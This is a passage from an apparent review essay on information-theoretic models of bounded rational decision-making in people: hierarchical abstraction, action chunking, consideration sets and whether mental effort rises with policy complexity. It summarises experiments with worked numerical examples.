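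All these models start from a known table of utilities. In *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*, Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019) instead have the system learn its groups from experience. A neural network selects among "experts", each of which can apply only a linear rule. In one task, the control signal has opposite effects on either side of zero. Two experts learned to cover one side each, and the selector used about 0.85 bits to choose between them. In another task, the system had to swing up and balance a two-part pendulum. Three of the five experts supplied were enough: one for pushing left, one for pushing right and one for applying no force.

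A single linear expert cannot solve the pendulum task optimally, but the team of experts eventually matched a standard nonlinear neural network. However, the selector was also a nonlinear network, and much more capable than the experts. The experiment shows that specialization can emerge without predefined groups, but it does not show that simple units can organize themselves without a capable selector.

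### Planning with coarse and fine maps

Each decision in planning a route affects the choices that follow. In *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017) therefore replace the utility of an action with its immediate reward plus the free energy of the position it leads to, slightly discounted because it lies in the future. This lowers the value of moves that will require more thinking later. They also add a penalty that rules out impossible moves, since a planner with little capacity might otherwise repeat a generally good move where an obstacle blocks it.

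They tested the method on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. The planner could also use four coarse cells, each covering a two-by-two block. With ample capacity it stayed on the fine grid, and as β fell it began to plan on the coarse one. This table gives the value of the planner's policy from the starting square, where higher is better:

| β | Prior policy adapts | Prior policy is fixed |
|---|---|---|
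| 100 | −4.22 | −4.22 |
| 5 | −4.27 | −4.35 |
| 0.5 | −4.33 | −7.39 |
| 0.05 | −10.5 | −11 |

At β = 0.5, a planner with a well-adapted habit lost very little, while one with a fixed habit lost a lot. Both had the coarse cells available, so the difference came from the habit. Because the researchers chose the coarse cells themselves and set a lower penalty for each move between them (0.15 instead of 0.55), the example covers when to use an abstraction but not how to find one.

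*A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) compares two ways to choose a map made by dividing a square into quarters and then dividing some of those quarters again. The first requires a certain amount of relevant information, such as where the obstacles are, and finds the map that meets the requirement with the fewest bits. The second sets a weight β on relevant information and minimizes total bits minus β times relevant bits, so a higher β favors more detail. The paper shows that every β produces a map that is best for some requirement, but that for some requirements no β produces the best map.

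For example, suppose eight of the 16 cells on a map are blocked. Two quarters have one blocked cell each, and the other two have three each. A map of the four quarters takes 2 bits and gives 0.19 bits of information about whether a cell is blocked. A map of all 16 cells takes 4 bits and gives 1 bit. The best choice is no map when β is below 4 and the full map when β is above 4. No value of β selects the map of quarters, although it takes the fewest bits to provide at least 0.1 bits of relevant information.

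A search that looks only one step ahead also fails on this example. Dividing the whole square into quarters isn't worthwhile on its own until β reaches 10.6, so a one-step search would leave the square undivided at any lower β. Q-tree search, the method that Larsson and colleagues build on, counts the value of later divisions and correctly produces the full map as soon as β passes 4. Their new algorithm finds all the values of β at which the best map changes and uses them to pick a β for a given requirement.

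In the one-level model, a person can fill such gaps by using one policy on some occasions and another on others, which a single fixed map doesn't allow. If people store abstractions more like fixed maps, describing a person by one value of β could miss abstractions they use.

### Which savings would a person notice?

A hierarchy can save effort that a count of bits doesn't measure. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) study a broad family of costs that rise as a decision maker becomes more certain. They prove that splitting a decision into choosing a group and then an item from it never raises these costs and can lower them. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the special case in which the costs of the two steps always add up to exactly the original cost. They suggest that it measures the minimum processing any strategy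 needs.

A mechanic looking for one of 16 equally likely faults may have to rule out 15 of them one at a time. If she first finds out which of four systems has failed, and then which of its four parts, she has to rule out at most three systems and three parts. Identifying the fault takes 4 bits of information either way, but the second search is much shorter. The groups help only if she can test a whole system at once, for example by telling an electrical fault from a fuel fault without checking every part.

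Reuse also saves work when the same group applies several times in a row. Suppose a doctor knows that the next five patients all have the same one of the three diseases in the medical example. Identifying the disease once and then each patient's type takes 6.6 bits, compared with 12.9 bits for starting afresh each time. These sums leave out the effort of learning the stored models in the first place, so a hierarchy suits problems that come up often. (A practised sequence of actions is another form of reuse, but it needs a model of behaviour over time.)

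Dividing the work between people can also save time. If two clinicians can each process 1.58 bits a minute, one can sort the next patient while the other treats the current one, and they finish a patient every minute. One clinician doing both steps would need about 1.6 minutes per patient. A person who uses the same attention for both steps saves no time by splitting them.

Other savings appear only because the calculation leaves out some of the work. If a receptionist has sorted the patients, the doctor needs fewer bits because the receptionist has done the rest of the work. If recalling the right stored model takes effort, a calculation that omits this effort overstates how much the hierarchy saves.

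This affects how to count a person's options. Someone with 2 bits of capacity may have four familiar actions in each of four settings, such as the kitchen and the office. The setting identifies which four actions apply, so 2 bits are enough to choose reliably among them. The person might use all 16 actions over a week, but they never have more than four effective options at once.

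## Why is a practised sequence cheaper than its separate steps?

A person's last action can narrow down what they do next, much as being in a kitchen or an office does. Someone who has just put toothpaste on a brush doesn't need to look around the bathroom to decide what comes next. If they have learned the sequence as a chunk, they need information from the situation mostly at the start.

Conditional policy complexity measures how much information about the situation people still need as they carry out a sequence. It is I(W;A|A₀), the average information that the situation W adds about the action A for someone who already knows the previous action A₀. Ordinary policy complexity, I(W;A), does not account for the previous action.

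Suppose a screen shows one of four cues, numbered 1 to 4, and a person always presses the matching key. The table compares four ways of producing the cues:

| Sequence of cues | Policy complexity | Conditional policy complexity |
|---|---|---|
| each cue at random | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1-2, 3 and 4 in random order | 2 bits | 1.19 bits |
| 1-2-3 and 4 in random order | 2 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1-2-3-4 over and over | 2 bits | 0 bits |

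All four keys come up equally often in every row, so ordinary policy complexity is always 2 bits. Conditional policy complexity depends on the order of the keys. In the third row, 2 always follows 1 and 3 always follows 2, so a person can make those presses without any information from the screen. After a 3 or a 4, the next key is equally likely to be 1 or 4, so choosing it takes 1 bit. Half of all presses come after a 3 or a 4, so conditional policy complexity averages half a bit per press.

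When the person responds only to the current cue, the effort saved equals I(A₀;A), the information that each action gives about the next. The previous action works like the group in a two-level hierarchy, because it selects the stored habit that the person starts from. This calculation again leaves out the effort of learning the habits, and here it also leaves out the effort of keeping one's place in the sequence.

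Lai (2024) uses this idea to explain why people chunk at all. In *Policy compression*, a Harvard doctoral thesis, Lai argues that chunking lets people reduce policy complexity without giving up reward, and reports experiments in which people used it to exploit regularities in the order of events. (Gershman Lab's *Working papers* also lists a 2025 journal article named after the idea, *Action chunking as conditional policy compression*, by Lai, Huang and Gershman.) In the table, chunking loses no reward because the chunks never vary. Most sequences outside a laboratory sometimes vary, and chunking them can reduce accuracy.

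A chunk should also be faster to perform than its separate steps if processing information takes time. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) reports some evidence for this from single choices, where people reduce their policy complexity under time pressure.

### How a chunk produces both speed and errors

*Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) models a task like the one in the table as a race between the four keys. The person presses the first key to reach a threshold of 1. The key that matches the cue advances by 0.5 per unit of time, and each of the other three advances by one sixth. Each key starts at the logarithm of the probability that the person gave it in advance, so an expected key starts closer to the threshold.

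Inside a chunk, the model treats the person as certain of the next key. That key starts from log 1, which is zero, and the others start from log 0.01, or about −4.6. Suppose that 3 follows 2 on 70% of occasions and that each of the other cues follows it on 10%. Ignoring the small random variation that the model adds to the speeds, the race after a 2 goes as follows:

| | Cue 3 appears, as expected | Another cue appears |
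|---|---|---|
| Person has not chunked 2-3 | right key after 2.7 units | right key after 6.6 units |
| Person has chunked 2-3 | right key after 2.0 units | wrong key after 6.0 units |

The chunk makes the person faster in both cases, but they now press 3 whatever the screen shows. If they had kept the true probabilities in mind, they would have settled on the right key before responding.

The model decides which chunks to form by minimizing

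w × average reaction time + (1 − w) × error rate,

so that w = 0 means caring only about accuracy and w = 1 means caring only about speed. It starts with the four single keys. It then repeatedly considers joining the two units that most often occur one after the other, and keeps the longer unit if this reduces the total. The chunk 1-2-3, for example, can grow out of 1-2.

In simulations on a sequence with no true chunks, the model's average chunk length rose with w. The model learned the true transition probabilities when w was 0, but when w was 1 it treated transitions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 as certain. Wu and colleagues therefore expected people to learn the real chunks in a sequence, but also to invent some when they are in a hurry.

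### People learn the chunks in a sequence

To test this, they recruited people online to press one of four keys whenever the matching cue appeared. A cross on the screen turned green or red to show whether the press was right, and the next cue came half a second later. Each person made 1,000 presses: 200 as a baseline, 600 in training and 200 in a final test.

In the first experiment, three groups trained on the first three kinds of sequence in the table at the start of this section. The researchers told everyone to be both fast and accurate. The baseline and the test used a different sequence, which was the same for all three groups. In that sequence, 2 followed 1 and 4 followed 3 with probability 0.9, while 3 followed 2 and 1 followed 4 with probability 0.7.

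The researchers used reaction times to sort each person's presses into fast and slow ones, and counted a slow press together with the fast ones right after it as a chunk. In training, people who saw 1-2 or 1-2-3 as a fixed unit produced the chunk 1-2 about 59 more times than people who saw random cues. This is weak evidence because the pair 1-2 came up about 150 times in the first group's training and only about 37 times in the random group's, so the first group had far more chances to produce it.

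The test blocks are a better comparison because everyone saw the same kind of sequence, and 1-2 came up about 40 times for each person. From baseline to test, the count of 1-2 chunks rose by about 7 more in both groups that trained on chunks than in the random group. The count of 1-2-3 chunks rose by 5.4 more in the group that trained on them. According to the method section, 122 of the 142 recruits remained after exclusions, but the degrees of freedom for these counts match all 142.

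Reaction times changed in a similar way. This table shows how much more each group sped up than the random group did, in standard deviations:

| Training sequence | Pressing 2 after 1 | Pressing 3 after 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2, 3 and 4 | 0.41 | −0.23 |
| 1-2-3 and 4 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

People who had practised 1-2 were relatively slow to press 3 afterwards, which could mean that they had learned 2 as the end of a chunk. It could also be because 3 followed 2 only a third of the time in their training, so they had less reason to expect it. Wu and colleagues accept that simple association between neighboring items is very hard to rule out in this experiment. They also expected the group that trained on 1-2-3 to press 2 and 3 at more similar speeds after training, but found no significant change.

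### People in a hurry chunk more

The second experiment used the sequence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 throughout, so there were no true chunks to learn. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other cues, perfect performance takes about 1 bit per press for someone who makes full use of the previous key. The researchers told one group to respond as fast as possible in training, even at the risk of mistakes, and the other to respond as accurately as possible, even if it slowed them down. They also paid each group for following its instructions.

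In training, the fast group was about 82 milliseconds quicker per press, and the accurate group's odds of pressing the right key were about 1.7 times as high. The researchers asked both groups to be fast and accurate in the final test, but differences remained. The fast group had gained 0.24 standard deviations more speed on the four common pairs than the accurate group, and its count of common two- and three-key chunks had risen by 6.4 more. The model that treats likely transitions as certain also fitted the fast group's reaction times better than the accurate group's.

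Both groups saw the same kind of sequence, so the statistics of the cues can't explain the difference. People who were in a hurry seem to have formed chunks and kept them for at least 200 presses after the hurry was over. This matters for estimating a person's options, because their chunks may reflect the pressures of an old job rather than what suits them now.

The result is less firm than one from a fully randomized comparison, because the researchers dropped 13 people from the fast group for being too slow in training and 10 from the accurate group for making too many mistakes. The remaining 90 had all managed to follow their instructions, so the two groups may have differed in more than the instructions they were given. The researchers also tested only the direction of the model's predictions and didn't compare the model with a wide range of alternatives.

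### The price is responsiveness

A person who runs a chunk without checking the situation can't react to a change until the chunk ends. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020) notes that researchers often define action chunks this way, as sequences carried out regardless of what happens between the first step and the last. Control engineers call this open-loop behaviour. In closed-loop behaviour, the person looks at each new situation before choosing the next step. A person can walk from the bed to the bedroom door either way, but someone who does it open-loop in the dark will trip over a suitcase that wasn't there yesterday.

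Psychologists call some of these mistakes action slips, as when a driver who means to stop at the post office follows the usual route home. *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum* (2026) reproduces them in a neural network with two parts, one modelled on the cortex and the other on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for habits. The cortical part can send only a small, noisy signal to the striatal part. After training, this signal steered the behaviour while the striatal part generated the detailed timing, and the network also showed chunking. In another simulation, from *Sensory Compression as a Unifying Principle for Action Chunking and Time Coding*, networks with a sensory bottleneck also learned chunks when their surroundings were predictable. Limited input can therefore be enough to produce chunks in a network, although a real brain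 may also form them for other reasons.

Longer chunks are more likely to go wrong. In the sequence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, someone who starts 1-2 without looking again will be right 90% of the time. The chance that all of 1-2-3-4 goes as expected is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%.

### When is it worth not looking?

The one-level model gives a condition. Suppose that the right key earns 1 point and a wrong key nothing. The expected key is right with probability p, and each of the others is right with probability ε. Start from a habit of always pressing the expected key, and give one of the others a tiny probability. Each round of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm then multiplies that tiny probability by about

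εe^β + pe^(−β) + 1 − p − ε.

For any positive β, this factor is above 1 only if e^β is greater than p/ε. Otherwise the other key dies out again, and the best policy is to press the expected key without reading the cue. The condition for running a step open-loop is therefore

β ≤ ln(p/ε),

with β in nats per point. In the second experiment by Wu and colleagues, if the remaining probability is again spread evenly, p/ε is 27 after cues 1 and 3 and 7 after cues 2 and 4. The limits are then 3.30 and 1.95. Someone with a β between the two should run 1-2 and 3-4 as chunks and read the screen before starting each one. Pressure for speed makes information more expensive, which lowers β, so this condition also predicts more chunking in the fast group. Below 1.95 it recommends never looking at all, but only because the calculation assumes that the person always knows which cue came last. Somebody who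 really never looked would soon lose their place.

At the limit of β = 3.30, a person responding to random cues would get 90% of them right, which is also how often 2 follows 1. So a person should stop reading the cue when the sequence predicts the next key at least as accurately as they could read the cue without any expectations.

This changes when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a step goes as usual 999 times in 1,000, doing it right earns 1 point, and β = 1. If responding correctly to the rare change also earns 1 point, the person should ignore the possibility. They should start watching for the change once missing it loses more than about 6.4 points. This average loss of less than 0.01 points per step is enough to justify watching because mutual information is small when a person hardly ever has to do anything different. Real vigilance takes effort even when nothing happens,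 so the threshold is probably higher for people.

Whether a chunk helps also depends on whether small errors correct themselves. *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a theoretical paper on robots that learn by imitation, identifies the system's stability as the key to when open-loop chunks help. A drawer is stable in this sense because its runners guide it back into line, so a person can push it shut without watching. A broom balanced on a fingertip is unstable because each small error grows. People can probably use long chunks for tasks like closing a drawer even when their movements are imprecise.

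Chunks therefore let a person reach some distant options, but switching partway through a chunk takes extra capacity. There are 1,024 ways to make five presses on four keys, and picking one from scratch takes 10 bits. A person with 2 bits of capacity can't do that. But if they have practised four of the sequences, 2 bits are enough to choose among those, so they have four effective options that lie five steps away. An estimate would be too high if it assumed they could switch sequences halfway through without using more capacity.

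### Chunking in working memory

Psychologists also use the word chunking for grouping items in working memory, which holds a few items for a short time. For example, it is easier to remember to buy dairy products, bread and fruit than milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* models this with a neural network based on the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum.

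The network sees several colored bars at different angles, one after another. It later sees one of the angles again and has to report that bar's color on a continuous color wheel. It has a limited number of separate stores. When a new color arrives, the network can store it exactly, ignore it, or merge it with the most similar stored color. It learns which to do from rewards.

Merging colors in memory makes them less precise but leaves room for others. Suppose a person sees two colors 40 degrees apart on the color wheel but has room to store only one. If they store the midpoint, they will be 20 degrees off whichever color they have to report. If they store one color exactly and guess the other, the guess will be off by 90 degrees on average, for an average error of 45 degrees across both colors. With room for only one color, merging gives a smaller average error whenever the two colors are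 less than 90 degrees apart.

In the simulations, networks that could merge colors did better than those that couldn't under a range of conditions. For example, a network reporting a red item made smaller errors when the other items were two similar greens than when they were a green and a pink. The networks that could merge did better even when the others had more stores than items to remember. According to the paper, a network with many stores has to learn which one to use for each item, while merging lets it reuse a few of them and learn faster. If this is also true of people, extra capacity might not help someone who hasn't learned to use it.

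These results come from a simulated brain, but the paper also cites earlier work in which people adjusted how much they merged items in response to rewards. In that work, the best performance involved more merging when there were more items to remember.

Both kinds of chunking save capacity by using a regularity, and both can cause errors when the regularity is imperfect. Merging relies on items being similar, whereas an action sequence relies on each step predicting the next. The steps themselves can be as different as putting a key in a lock and turning on a light. Merging is closer to abstraction, because the person treats several items alike. It can also happen within seconds of seeing new items, while a practised sequence takes repetition.

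Abstraction and chunking also differ in whether they lose detail and whether a person can recover it. Merging two different colors always loses some precision, but a sequence that never varies can run as a chunk without loss. Someone who remembers only "dairy" can't work out in the shop whether they needed milk or cheese, whereas someone partway through a practised sequence can often stop and look.

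## Do people choose more coarsely when capacity is short?

If people group situations because they can't process every difference, they should use coarser groups when a task gets harder or time runs short. The researchers who devised the animal-naming game tested this on people, replacing the animals with ellipses so they could adjust how hard each judgment was.

### Judging ellipses at three levels of precision

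In each trial, a person watched a half-second video of moving dots. Some of the dots traced an ellipse, which had one of 12 shapes between almost a vertical line and almost a circle. The person then touched a button to show how round it was. The buttons formed three rows, each covering the whole range of shapes:

| Buttons in the row | Points for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.8 |
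| 3 | 0.6 |

A wrong answer earned nothing. These payoffs match those of the animal game, so the best policies are the same too.

The researchers limited people's capacity by hiding the ellipse among random dots at three levels of difficulty and by allowing either 5 seconds or 450 milliseconds for the response. This gave six conditions, with 600 trials in each. A simple computer program could identify every ellipse even in the hardest videos, so the information was always on the screen, but people couldn't extract all of it.

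Eleven people, including the lead author, each spent about seven hours on the task over two days. They differed a lot in which rows they favored, but on average chose coarser answers as the task became harder. They got about 60% of answers right in the hardest videos and about 70% in the others, and their average score fell only slightly. Harder videos reduced the mutual information between ellipse and answer more than the short time limit did.

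All participants went through the conditions in the same order, from easiest to hardest. The researchers chose this order so that practice would work against the effect they expected, but tiredness could have contributed to the effect. The sample of eleven, which included one of the experimenters, is also weak evidence about people in general.

The shift to coarser answers also doesn't show that people are avoiding mental effort. Suppose a person would be right 50% of the time with the small buttons, 72% with the medium ones and 90% with the large ones. The medium buttons then earn the most, at 0.58 points on average. If a harder video lowers these rates to 30%, 52% and 80%, the large buttons earn the most, at 0.48 points. Anyone who wants points and has a rough idea of their own accuracy should switch. The researchers accept that noisy perception and limited information largely describe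 the same thing, and they use the amount of noise to measure the limit.

### Where people fell short of the best policy

With no information, the best possible score is 0.2 points. The researchers measured efficiency as a person's gain over that score, divided by the largest gain possible with the mutual information in the person's answers. Efficiency was about 70%. For example, 1.13 bits is enough to average 0.59 points, but a person with 70% efficiency would average 0.47.

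People made good use of additional information. Each extra bit in the easier conditions raised their scores by 0.22 points, close to the 0.21 that the model predicts. Their scores fell short of the model's predictions by a similar amount throughout, which suggests a constraint that the model leaves out.

Their answers also differed from the best policy in three ways:

- People sometimes used all three rows in one condition, while the best policy never uses more than two.
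- Their mistakes were mostly near misses, while the best policy spreads mistakes evenly.
- They gave more precise answers for the flattest and roundest ellipses, while the best policy treats all 12 shapes alike.

The researchers tried several explanations for this:

| Possible explanation | How well it fitted |
|---|---|
| Habits didn't adapt to each condition | Among the worst. It can't account for the way people changed rows between conditions. |
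| People valued the points differently, for example because they disliked risk | Slightly better than the basic model, but efficiency dropped to about 60%, and it still treats all shapes alike. |
| A near miss felt better than a wide miss | Accounts for the near misses and for some of the extra precision at the extremes, but efficiency stayed at about 70%. |
| Answers followed a bell curve around the right one | Accounts for near misses, but predicts that people move to a finer row only once they are perfect in a coarser one. |
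| Perception was noisy | The best fit to people's answers, but people used the smallest buttons at lower precision than it predicts. |

A two-level hierarchy, with separate limits for choosing a row and choosing a button, best predicted which row people used. In the basic model, the choice of row doesn't depend on the ellipse. When neighboring shapes are easy to confuse, a hierarchy can use the small buttons for the extreme shapes and larger ones for the shapes in between.

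The failure of fixed habits matters because most of the models assume that a person's prior policy adapts to the task. It seems to have adapted here within a few hundred trials. But the researchers supplied the groups by drawing three rows of buttons. People only had to choose among those groups, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have formed similar ones without the panel.

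### Falling back on frequent actions

The theory also predicts which mistakes people will make. The best limited policy chooses each action in proportion to how often the person uses it overall, multiplied by a factor that depends on the action's value in the current situation. Suppose a person presses key A 60% of the time and keys B and C 20% each. When C is the right key and the other two are equally wrong, the person should mistakenly press A three times as often as B, whatever their β.

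*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* describes three tests of this prediction with 200 people recruited online. In each task, they saw one of three pictures and had to learn which of three keys to press. Effect sizes below are in standard deviations of the difference across people, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

In the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, which made its key the most frequent. When people made mistakes on the other two pictures, they chose that key more often than the other wrong one, although the two were equally unlikely to be rewarded. The effect sizes were 0.25 and 0.15. People showed no such preference when all the pictures were equally common.

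In the second task, one key always earned a reward for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had another key that always did. People preferred the shared key for both of those pictures, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34. They earned more reward with lower policy complexity than in a version where each picture had its own key. The shared key let them ignore some differences between the pictures without losing any reward.

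The third task cut the time limit from 2 seconds to 1. Two of the three pictures had the same best key. Under the shorter limit, people pressed that key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong (an effect of 0.32). They did not make more of the corresponding mistakes on the other two pictures, so time pressure seems to have pushed them towards that key rather than just making them careless. Policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations, and reward by 0.49.

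To study memory load, Lai and Gershman reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned different numbers of pictures. People preferred the frequent wrong key however many pictures they learned, and the preference grew slightly with the number of pictures. The increase wasn't steady, though, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

### Rival explanations

Lai and Gershman compared their account with two others. The first is standard reinforcement learning, in which a person learns the value of each key for each picture and chooses the more valuable keys more often. The second adds a working memory that holds a few pictures accurately for a short time. Neither penalizes policy complexity, so both predict that people will use two equally good keys equally often. Both also predict that people with more complex policies will respond faster, but these people responded more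 slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67.

Five versions of the model with limited policy complexity fitted the data about equally well, so the study supports the general idea more than any one version. Most people also earned less than their policy complexity allowed, so they had other sources of error.

Simple habit might explain some of the results. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalyzed seven datasets from 594 people doing similar learning tasks. A model combining fast working memory with a slower, habit-like process explained their learning best. The rival models that Lai and Gershman rejected had no such habit process. If people tend to repeat whatever key they have pressed most, they would favor frequent keys without weighing reward against information. This wouldn't necessarily explain why the tendency grows under time pressure,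 but responding from habit could plausibly be faster than responding from memory.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to established routines. The sessions averaged 35 minutes, and people saw most pictures only 30 times in a block. The best limited policy describes someone whose habits have already settled, while these people were still learning.

Time pressure may make choices coarser by making information too slow to use. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, varied the pause between trials in blocks of fixed duration. Suppose a quick answer takes 0.4 seconds and earns 0.5 points on average, while a careful one takes 0.8 seconds and earns 0.7. With no pause, quick answers earn 1.25 points a second and careful ones 0.88. With a 2-second pause after each answer, careful answers earn more, at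 0.25 points a second compared with 0.21 for quick ones.

The 198 people in the experiment behaved accordingly, responding more slowly, using more complex policies and relying less on the most frequent key when pauses were longer. In a second experiment, with 99 people, policy complexity and response times both rose with the number of pictures. A standard model in which possible responses race to a threshold reproduced the rise in complexity but not the pattern of response times. The researchers think it failed because it doesn't account for how often people had used each action.

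### Leaving actions out altogether

So far the people in these experiments have had only a few actions to choose from, and the models assume they keep all of them in mind. Someone using a program with 2,000 commands can't do that. Psychologists call the actions a person keeps in mind their consideration set.

*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) added consideration sets to the theory and tested the result. On each trial, people saw one of six pictures and could press any of seven keys. Each picture had its own key, which earned 1 point, while the keys for the other pictures lost 0.18 points. The seventh key was safe and earned 0.2 points for every picture. People did one block of 96 trials at each of three time limits (2 seconds, 1 second and half a second) and lost a point whenever they missed the limit.

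The payoffs show why it matters which keys a person considers:

| Keys considered | What the person does | Information | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe key only | always presses it | 0 bits | 0.20 |
| all seven | presses the right picture's key 51% of the time and never the safe key | 0.45 bits | 0.42 |
| safe key and two others | answers two pictures correctly and presses the safe key for the other four | 1.25 bits | 0.47 |
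| all seven | presses the right picture's key 76% of the time and never the safe key | 1.25 bits | 0.72 |

A person who considers only three keys does slightly better than someone who makes rough use of all of them, but needs almost three times as much information. With the same 1.25 bits, they could have earned 0.72 points instead of 0.47 by using all the keys. But someone who uses no information loses nothing by considering only the safe key. People need to consider fewer actions when they make fewer distinctions.

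All eleven of the researchers' predictions held in the 75 people they analyzed. With shorter time limits, people had lower policy complexity, used fewer different keys, pressed the safe key more often and earned less. They responded more slowly when they used more keys or had more complex policies. After accounting for policy complexity, the researchers could not tell whether using more keys slowed people further, because the result depended on how many presses a key needed to count as used.

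The reward from each extra bit of policy complexity was about 0.02 points higher for every additional key people used. People with more complex policies fell further below the best score possible for their information, but this shortfall grew less if they used more keys. It therefore makes sense to increase policy complexity and the number of keys together, and people tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.67. Some of this correlation is automatic, since someone who uses three keys can't have a policy complexity above 1.58 bits. But for most numbers of keys, people's policy complexity wasn't spread evenly below the limit, so the limit alone doesn't seem to explain the correlation.

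The keys a person presses are only a rough guide to the ones they consider, because they may consider a key and reject it, or press one by accident. Thirteen people used many keys, usually six or seven, with little regard for the picture, and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people may not have known which keys were rewarded. Excluding these 13 people didn't change the main conclusions. But the researchers had already excluded 26 of their 101 recruits for missing too many time limits, so the results may not apply to people who cope badly with time pressure.

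### Dropping an action is different from grouping it

A cook who treats penne and fusilli alike can still serve fusilli to a guest who asks for it, but a cook who has forgotten there is fusilli in the cupboard can't serve it until something reminds them, however carefully they think about what the guest wants.

In the mathematics, an action outside the consideration set has a prior probability of zero, so it stays at zero however high β is. Grouped actions keep some probability, so a person can begin to distinguish them once the difference is worth the information needed. In Liu and Gershman's account, reducing policy complexity moves a person along the curve that shows the best reward for each amount of information, while dropping useful actions puts them on a lower curve.

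An estimate of a person's options should therefore distinguish between forgetting actions and struggling to choose among them. More time would not increase the forgetful cook's effective options, but a reminder could. Someone who knows all the actions but can't work out which one fits would benefit more from extra time.

Dropping actions can still be sensible if a person keeps the right ones. Liu and Gershman ran simulations with 16 situations and 32 actions that had random payoffs. Simulated decision makers who considered only a few actions did better when they favored actions that paid well across many situations than when they picked at random. The advantage was clearest at low policy complexity, where a decision maker can do little to fit the action to the situation. It disappeared in versions that corrected for having favored those actions. This supports a habit of thinking first of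 generally useful actions, but a person with that habit may overlook an action that is excellent in one rare situation.

### Does every bit cost the same?

Most of the models described so far subtract a fixed penalty of 1/β for each unit of information. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, tested this assumption in four experiments in which people matched keys to pictures. People used more complex policies when pauses were longer, there were more pictures or rewards were larger. But they used less information than would have earned them the most, even after the researchers accounted for response time. This suggests that complex policies also take mental effort.

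The researchers then compared three versions of that cost, where I is policy complexity:

- no mental cost
- a fixed price per bit, θ₁I
- a rising price per bit, θ₁I + θ₂I².

If θ₁ and θ₂ are both 0.1, for example, the rising penalty deducts 0.2 points for the first bit and 0.4 for the second. The scores below measure how well each version predicted data the researchers had left out when fitting it. Higher is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

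| What the experiment varied | People | No cost | Fixed price | Rising price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pause of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 | −404 | 134 | 162 |
| 2, 4 or 6 pictures | 99 | −418 | −142 | −105 |
| 2, 6 or 7 pictures | 153 | −862 | −256 | −222 |
| larger reward of 0.025 or 2.5 cents | 119 | −520 | −276 | −149 |

A rising penalty on complex policies gave better predictions every time, but adding any penalty improved the predictions much more than changing its shape did. The evidence that complex policies carry a mental penalty is therefore stronger than the evidence that the penalty rises. The researchers also planned the comparison of shapes after collecting the data, and they tested only one rising shape.

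The last experiment best separates mental effort from time, because every trial lasted 1.5 seconds however fast the person responded. It also gave the rising-price model its largest lead over the fixed-price model, but this lead depends on a questionable assumption. In the low-reward condition, performing perfectly instead of carelessly over the whole block earned less than one extra cent, so a person who cared only about money shouldn't have tried. People tried anyway, so to make the models fit, the researchers assumed that a correct answer in this condition felt worth 75% as much as one in the high-reward condition.

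*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) still uses the fixed penalty on information, applying it to simulated learners that cross a grid while avoiding holes or a cliff. It also assumes that response time rises in proportion to the amount of information used. When the penalty was high, the learners responded quickly in most places but stayed slow near the dangers. They also lost less reward when the grid suddenly changed, although they earned less in the long run. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't help decide between the two kinds of penalty.

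If the price does rise, much of the theory survives. The best policy still lies on the same curve of reward against information. The person should stop where the next bit would earn exactly what it costs:

gain in utility per extra bit = θ₁ + 2θ₂I.

The right-hand side replaces a fixed penalty for using information, so the person's β falls as they use more information. A β measured in an easy task would then be too high for a demanding one.

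Some changes of abstraction would also be more gradual if the penalty per bit rose as a person used more bits. In the example with two tasks and a compromise action, a person facing a fixed penalty should abandon the compromise all at once when that penalty falls below about 0.39 points per bit. If the penalty instead starts at 0.3 points per bit and rises by 0.4 for each bit used, the person should use about 0.21 bits and choose the compromise roughly half the time.

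Splitting a decision into two steps could also save effort. If effort is the square of the number of bits processed, choosing among 16 equally likely items at once takes 4², or 16 units. Choosing one of four groups and then one of its four items takes 2² + 2², or 8 units, although the total is still 4 bits. This works only if the effort of the second step doesn't depend on the bits already processed in the first. The experiments used single choices, so they couldn't test this.

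If information gets harder to use as people use more of it, their capacity would also be hard to measure. Liu and colleagues point out that people may stop using more information because it has become too demanding, well before they reach any fixed limit. Lai and Gershman found that people's policy complexity was moderately consistent across three tasks, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57, but they couldn't tell whether this reflected ability or effort. Someone who reliably distinguishes four options when little is at stake may distinguish more when the outcome matters, so anyone counting a person's effective options should report how high the stakes were.

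People may not always try to avoid complexity. Lai and Gershman cite evidence that in some games without an explicit reward, people prefer empowerment, or more control over what happens, even though it can require a more complex policy.

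## Can an observer find out which abstractions a person has?

To take account of a person's abstractions, an AI assistant has to infer them from what the person does, how long they take and what they say. Psychologists have the same problem, and their experiments give some idea of how much this evidence reveals.

### What do people learn?

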